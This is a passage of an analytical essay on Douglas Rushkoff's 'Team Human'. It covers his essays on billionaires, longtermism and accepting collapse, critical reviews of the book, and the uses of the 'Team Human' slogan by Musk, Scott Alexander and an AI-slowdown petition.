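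### From bunkers to government policy

In his October essay *The Intentional Collapse*, Rushkoff (2025) says the five men's worldview now informs US government policy. He argues that the rich expect the economy and the climate to break down whatever anyone does, so they are getting as much land and money as they can while building a force to control everyone else. He says they are even willing to hasten the collapse if that keeps them in charge of what is left. He calls this "controlled demolition".

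The policies he lists are mostly matters of public record, including tariffs, mass firings of federal employees and cuts to health programmes. The harm they do to poorer people can be debated on ordinary economic grounds, but the motive he gives for them is conjecture. As evidence that the rich have given up on the climate, Rushkoff points to private conferences held by conglomerates that fund climate denial, where speakers discuss what rising seas will do to housing finance. He names none of these conferences. Even if he is right about them, a bank that lends on coastal houses has to plan for rising seas, and doing so doesn't mean it wants them.

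He also says a new rule requiring soldiers to shave is "all about" keeping black men, who are more prone to a painful skin condition caused by shaving, out of units that might be sent against American cities. The rule could have that effect without anyone intending it, and he cites no document or official to show that anyone did. Tariffs also have a more familiar explanation, since many supporters believe they bring factories back.

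Rushkoff also came to attribute more power to the rich. In 2018 he was struck that the men felt unable to influence the future. By 2025 he describes people with their outlook as orchestrating the collapse of a state. Part of this change is real, because Trump's return to office gave some very rich people direct influence over policy. But if they are that powerful, they could also repair what they expect to break. Rushkoff wonders why anyone would rather be super-wealthy in an awful world than quite wealthy in a happy one, and answers that they don't think the happy world is possible. Simple greed or a mistaken economic theory would explain the same policies and require much less foresight.

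### The argument against longtermism

In July 2026 Rushkoff turned to the philosophy that he thinks excuses all this. He had declined to debate William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. He said he couldn't justify the time and travel. *Summer of Ludd and the New Presentist Activism* (Rushkoff, 2026) sets out the thoughts he had while preparing for the debate. In it he criticizes longtermism, which MacAskill defines in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill argues that future people matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go.

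Rushkoff replies that nobody may trade living people for hypothetical ones, least of all for "post-human life forms". He takes the argument from Albert Camus, who fell out with Jean-Paul Sartre in 1952. As Rushkoff tells it, Sartre and the Marxists held that history has a direction and the revolution requires sacrifices, while Camus held that any system that puts a hypothetical future above living people has already gone wrong. Rushkoff says that once a future gain can justify present cruelty, that cruelty has no limit. He asks whether a data centre may take the drinking water of one child today if it could save ten children from thirst tomorrow.

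He simplifies the quarrel. In his published reply to Camus, Sartre said that he too found the Soviet labour camps inadmissible, but he objected just as strongly to how the anti-communist press used them. Still, Camus did argue against killing for the sake of history, and he had plenty of evidence from the twentieth century.

It is harder to say whether the argument applies to MacAskill, who does not propose to take anyone's water. *What We Owe the Future* warns that calculations which seem to justify a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and it allows that doing harm may be wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. This is a limiting principle, which Rushkoff says longtermism lacks. He can point out that the warning didn't restrain Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, who committed a huge fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. The principle offers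 little protection if readers ignore it and act on their calculations.

There is also a trade-off that involves no crime. In *Book Tour*, a review that much prefers Rushkoff's book to MacAskill's, Christman (2022) credits effective altruists with buying mosquito nets for people in parts of Africa with malaria. If a donor moves that money to research on the far future, some living children may die as a result. Rushkoff should press this case because longtermists do face it. But he would have to explain why funding the research is worse than funding a local farm, which also leaves those children without nets.

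Rushkoff's earlier work makes it hard for him to say that future people don't count. According to Christman, the 2022 book invokes a Haudenosaunee Confederacy principle that decisions should give equal weight to people seven generations from now. Those people are as hypothetical as the future people MacAskill writes about. In the new essay, Rushkoff calls the future "imaginary", then suggests that acting rightly in the present may also produce the best long-term results, because the world might be like a fractal, in which each small part mirrors the whole. He admits that this takes a leap of faith. At least some kind acts don't scale up in the way he hopes. For example, burning coal to heat a poor family's house is kind this winter but harmful over a century.

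Two of his factual claims need correcting. He calls longtermism "the philosophical engine of AI acceleration", but even *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in *Radical Philosophy*, reports that longtermists rank AI with the wrong values among the most likely threats to humanity's survival. Many of them want AI development slowed for that reason. Longtermists do bear some responsibility for the AI race, because they helped to fund some of the leading laboratories in the hope of making them safer. But Rushkoff's best example of accelerationist reasoning is an argument from inevitability, like Sutton's, and has nothing to do with future people. He quotes Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, saying that the only real choice is to hasten the revolution or "wait for others to initiate it".

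Rushkoff also claims that effective altruists "don't know from Derek Parfit", the British moral philosopher. This is badly wrong about the movement's philosophers. MacAskill's book discusses Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one, and Christman notes that MacAskill accepts it. Parfit was also an important source for longtermism. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Rushkoff concedes that MacAskill is less simplistic than his followers, and perhaps he means only technology executives who have read neither MacAskill nor Parfit, though he doesn't name any.

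### Accepting collapse

In *Embracing Apocalypse*, published on 1 September, Rushkoff (2026) describes cancelling a talk to activists on averting apocalypse and sitting for days beside a dying relative. At first he resented it, because he could do nothing for her. Then he took her hand, felt that his presence was helping her to die, and began to think of himself as "an agent of care" instead of an agent of change. He now proposes treating industrial civilisation as a dying patient. He says people should meet their neighbours, check on the elderly after extreme weather and soften the impact of a collapse he now considers inevitable.

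This is hard to reconcile with what Rushkoff says about the rich. In 2018 he criticised the five men for "accepting the darkest of all scenarios". In October 2025 he called the elite "pessimistic downers" and told his readers to "refuse to see the world as ending". Yet in the September 2026 essay he says that he accepted the inevitability of collapse about five years earlier, which would be before he published the book and well before he gave readers that advice. He had hinted at this acceptance in Current Affairs' *The Apocalyptic Delusions of the Silicon Valley Elite* (2023), where he said that climate change was already "baked in" but would not mean the end of the world.

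That qualification removes some of the contradiction. He expects a way of organising society to end and hopes a kinder one will follow, while the men at the resort expected to need collars and locks. He also hedges, recalling a nurse who told his father that accepting hospice care "doesn't mean you have to die". He thinks people might still avoid some of the catastrophes if enough of them cared for one another. That is close to the advice he gave at the resort, and it suggests that he doesn't entirely believe the catastrophes are inevitable, even though he has accepted them as such.

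Care is certainly a better response than escape. Someone who expects collapse and learns the neighbours' names harms nobody if it never comes, and makes a power cut or a heatwave easier to survive. Hoarding land and training guards makes things worse for others whether or not the collapse comes. Rushkoff's answer seems right if the question is how to treat people in a disaster that nobody can stop.

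The difference is not enough if the disaster can be stopped. Rushkoff calls strategy a "psychological defense mechanism" that lets people look away from the neighbour suffering in front of them. But arms control, flood defences and limits on dangerous AI all need strategy, and they protect people no neighbour can reach. He thanks the activists who still do this work, but gives everyone else a reason to leave it to them. Hospice care is right only when medicine can't save the patient, and his relative's doctors had tried antibiotics before he sat down beside her bed.

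## How the book and the phrase have been received

Reviews of *Team Human* were mixed, and they came out before almost all of these essays. Literary Hub's *What The Reviewers Say* counts two positive reviews, one mixed and one pan. The publisher, Norton, quotes more favorable passages. It includes *The Wall Street Journal*'s praise for the book's "infectious élan", but the paper's reviewer, Steven Poole, went on to say that its "fractured attention and shallow detail" often seemed as much a symptom of the problem as a solution. Norton also quotes *New Scientist* calling Rushkoff's cause "worthy", which doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer liked the book.

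The warmest review came from the astrophysicist Adam Frank, writing for American public radio in Michigan Public's *'Team Human' Stresses That The Future Lies In Connection And Cooperation*. He found the book "remarkably brief and accessible" and thought readers would want to share it. The Earthbound Report, a blog, called it "a joy to read". Critics tend to object to what Rushkoff left out to achieve the readability that admirers tend to praise.

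### Too many targets

In November 2018 Publishers Weekly called the book a "scattershot jeremiad" whose complaints ran from the robot takeover to the inauthenticity of digital sound. That criticism best fits the passage comparing vinyl with digital formats, which Poole thought "thoroughly garbled". A CD reproduces audible sound more accurately than a record does, though plenty of people prefer the record. Rushkoff didn't need the example, since neither format connects the listener with other people.

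The best reply is that many of the book's targets belong to one story, which Frank identifies. In it, rulers stay one step ahead of everyone else in communication technology. Kings used writing to keep track of grain and property, while their subjects could only listen to proclamations. Printing led their subjects to learn to read, but kings controlled the presses. The web let everyone publish, but a few companies took over the platforms.

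In *A Road to Nowhere*, the Washington Free Beacon's reviewer thought it bizarre to claim that kings had monopolised writing to control their subjects. The claim is more plausible than that, because much of the earliest surviving writing consists of accounts. The book's argument about printing is shakier, since Luther's pamphlets spread across Germany against the wishes of both pope and emperor, which shows that rulers have sometimes lagged behind their subjects in using a new medium. Still, this history of media and power gives the book more unity than *Publishers Weekly* allowed.

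### Assertion in place of argument

*Publishers Weekly* also accused Rushkoff of offering "free-associative metaphor" where he needed analysis. Its best example is his claim that politicians now leave trade blocs and "demand the construction of walls" because computer code consists of ones and zeros. Rulers built walls along their frontiers long before computers, and the same binary code ran the banks and container ports behind the trade boom of the 1990s. A better argument would be that social media rewards people for sorting each other into camps, which helps politicians who promise walls. Researchers could test that argument, and it doesn't depend on binary code. Rushkoff's claim is also hard to reconcile with the reluctance to blame technology that he expressed to Knowledge at Wharton.

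The same review quotes his prediction that capitalism's demand for growth will require a civilisation-changing innovation every month or even every week. An economy doesn't need this to grow at two or three per cent a year, because many small improvements can produce that growth.

Matthews noticed that Rushkoff makes claims without stopping to explain them, and joked that language so free of doubt was "less human". But she also defended the style, arguing that a moral argument usually leaves little room for doubt. Her defence applies to the claim that people should not serve their own tools. It doesn't apply to the book's claims about trade policy or vinyl, which are factual and don't become true by being written as a manifesto.

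Rushkoff's own defence, which he gave to Epstein, is that he sees the book less as an argument than as an experience. He compared it to a poem or a film and said he wanted to convey a "celebration of being human". This concedes a great deal, because a poem can remind people of their dignity but probably won't persuade someone who thinks that machines should replace them. Rushkoff took the book's name from his quarrel with such a person. He also abandoned the defence almost at once, adding, "But really, the book is arguing" that people too easily reverse figure and ground, so he still owes his readers reasons.

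In *Human After All* he described the book differently again, as "almost a piece of literary software" that lets readers "embed their brain with a programme" for resisting manipulative platforms. He may have meant this playfully, but it is an odd description of a book that warns against mechanomorphism. It also makes the problem worse, because a programme runs without giving readers the chance to disagree, as they can with an argument.

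### Anticapitalism presented as humanism

*Publishers Weekly* complained of the book's "anticapitalist posturing". The *Free Beacon* reviewer thought Rushkoff had applied the motto "Capitalism bad / Socialism good" to everything technological. Some passages do invite this criticism. The Earthbound Report quotes one in which people are "at best an asset to be exploited" and capital carries on until it "runs out of world to consume". The objection has some force, since planned economies have also judged people by their output. The Soviet Union, for example, made Alexei Stakhanov a national hero for the amount of coal he dug.

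The remedies Rushkoff favours are mostly compatible with markets. A drivers' cooperative still sells rides, and a founder who accepts a lower valuation still has investors. He mainly objects to the demand for endless growth, and his position would be easier to defend if he always put it that way. His humanism also doesn't depend on his economics, since someone who likes markets can still believe that a person is worth more than the price of their labour.

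The reviewer for the *Free Beacon*, a conservative paper, called the book "sadly adolescent" but found "real gemstones" in it. He agreed that digital technology had caused some of the harms Rushkoff describes, including isolation, but thought Rushkoff lacked a clear idea of why computers had caused them or what to do about them.

### Weak remedies

The same reviewer quoted Rushkoff's claim that "human beings can intervene in the machine" and asked how. Poole found the concrete suggestions "rather thin". Frank disagreed and credited Rushkoff with "a pretty clear idea" of how to put things right, but the solution he reported was to find new ways to connect and cooperate, followed by "Find the others". The Earthbound Report was more specific, picking out open-source software, commons and platform cooperatives.

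Team Human ends by calling for a new renaissance, and readers who accept the call will want to know what to do next. It is fair to reply that Rushkoff never claimed to have written a blueprint and that he can be right about the problem without having a solution, but this is only a limited defense of the book.

The *Free Beacon*'s reviewer doubted Rushkoff's claim to stand between the transhumanists and the Luddites, joking that there weren't enough prominent opponents of technology to fill a Volkswagen microbus. The joke has dated, since by Rushkoff's account there were enough for a festival called the Summer of Ludd, held in New York's East Village in the summer of 2026.

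### The missing opponents

Rushkoff aimed much of the book at transhumanists, but the named reviewers include no transhumanists, no one who builds AI, and no scholar who might have checked its evolutionary biology. The closest to a specialist's verdict came from Fair Observer's reviewer, who said that he and his wife, Criscillia Benford, had independently reached Rushkoff's conclusions through neurophysics and literature. He took this as a sign of an emerging "universal set of truths". The agreement is weak support for the book, because he also said that the couple liked Rushkoff and had been guests on his podcast, and the other sources he cited included the novels *Brave New World* and *Fahrenheit 451*.

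The book's form may be partly responsible, because an opponent has little reason to piece its argument together before refuting it.

At least one AI researcher, the machine translation pioneer De Kai, did appear on the podcast. In 2025 he said that people must learn to "parent" AI, and that how they behave in front of it matters more than what they tell it. He came as an ally, but his metaphor would also suit a successionist, since parents generally expect their children to outlive them and take over.

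### The podcast and Rushkoff's standing

The podcast began in July 2016, a few weeks before the essay that announced it, and had reached episode 330 by July 2025. Its first-year guests included debt activists and cooperative organisers, but the dozen most recent episodes Team Human listed in summer 2025 featured a comedian, a pop artist who is also a magician, and a historian of LSD blotter paper. David Bollier, who writes about the commons, continued the economic discussions. Rushkoff introduced another guest, Vanessa Machado de Oliveira, the author of *Hospicing Modernity*, as his "favorite civilizational doula". A year later, he was himself calling for death doulas for civilisation.

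Bell and Chaplin (2025) called the *Team Human* podcast "required listening for skeptics of artificial intelligence" in *Douglas Rushkoff on Being the Intellectual Dominatrix of Billionaire Tech Bros*, a November 2025 interview for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Rushkoff, the host, was less skeptical than his audience at the time. A few months earlier he had titled an episode "Don't Shoot the Messenger: AI is not the problem" and argued that each supposed problem with AI came from people's lack of imagination. He has since moved closer to his listeners' view. In September 2026 he wrote that the primary purpose of AI was to keep Nvidia's chips in production, a strange claim given that AI had saved him hours of paperwork.

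Bell and Chaplin also asked him about 2050. In the worst case, he said, "we will have ceased to be". In the better case, a few large news organisations will collaborate on complicated stories while small local outlets flourish.

Journalists now seem to seek Rushkoff out mostly for his views on the very rich. *Internet-Pionier Rushkoff* (Geets, 2026), a June interview in the Austrian magazine *profil*, was about Peter Thiel and the technology billionaires' fantasies of ruling the world. The headline attributed to him the claim that the billionaires want to become gods.

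### Musk on Team Human

In July 2026, Rushkoff wrote that "Team Human is actual humans, not an idea," and that this is not what Elon Musk means by "I'm on Team Human". He added that Musk is "not even a Patreon subscriber". Rushkoff didn't say when Musk had used those words, but Musk said something very similar in July 2024, when he asked the broadcaster Jordan Peterson, "If humans are not going to be on team human, who is?" (Faithwire, 2024).

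Musk was recalling an argument in which Larry Page had called him a speciesist. Like Rushkoff on his panel, he accepted the label, and told Peterson he was "a speciesist in favor of humans instead of machines". He said the exchange was the final straw that made him want a new AI company to counterbalance Google. That company was OpenAI, and he told the story again in April 2026 when he testified in his lawsuit against it, as Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* reports.

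The blogger Scott Alexander also used the phrase in this dispute, in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *Should The Future Be Human?* He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own, yet Alexander bets that "even Larry Page would support Team Human". He is probably right, but people may resist anyone who comes to kill them, so Page could fight the aliens and still welcome a successor that took over peacefully.

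Musk's position has become less clear. In an August 2014 post, quoted at the start of Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further role. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took this to mean that machines should replace humans, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that Musk would be content without humans as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

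That may be unfair to Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he continued to warn about the risks of AI. In December he refused to reduce humans to a bootloader, according to *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He expected digital intelligence to exceed human intelligence so far that people might look like a tribe of chimpanzees beside it. But he argued that humans are civilisation's best safety net, because they have proved themselves on Earth over a long time and nobody has yet shown that a superintelligence is reliable. He therefore wants people to have more children and settle other planets.

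Musk and Rushkoff can share the slogan because it identifies a side but not its goals. Both reject Page's view that preferring humans is a prejudice. Musk wants to protect the species and spread consciousness through the universe, and a driver losing her job to a robot taxi sets back neither goal. Rushkoff is concerned with people alive now, including that driver. Musk could fairly answer that a catastrophe would kill a great many living people, and that he is trying to insure against one while Rushkoff is only trying to make civilisation's decline more bearable.

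His December argument, though, has a weakness that Rushkoff identified in 2016. It values humans for their usefulness, in this case their reliability, so it would no longer hold once machines proved more reliable. Musk's answer to Peterson, that he was simply on the side of humans, was safer because it didn't depend on how useful humans are.

The most specific use of the phrase came in the autumn of 2026, when a group of YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, including the engineer Mark Rober, launched a #TeamHuman petition. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the campaign's website, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Governments would track the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, and a watchdog modelled on the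 International Atomic Energy Agency would check that countries complied. Rushkoff now distrusts this kind of grand strategy, but the proposal directly answers the *Free Beacon*'s question about how people are supposed to intervene.
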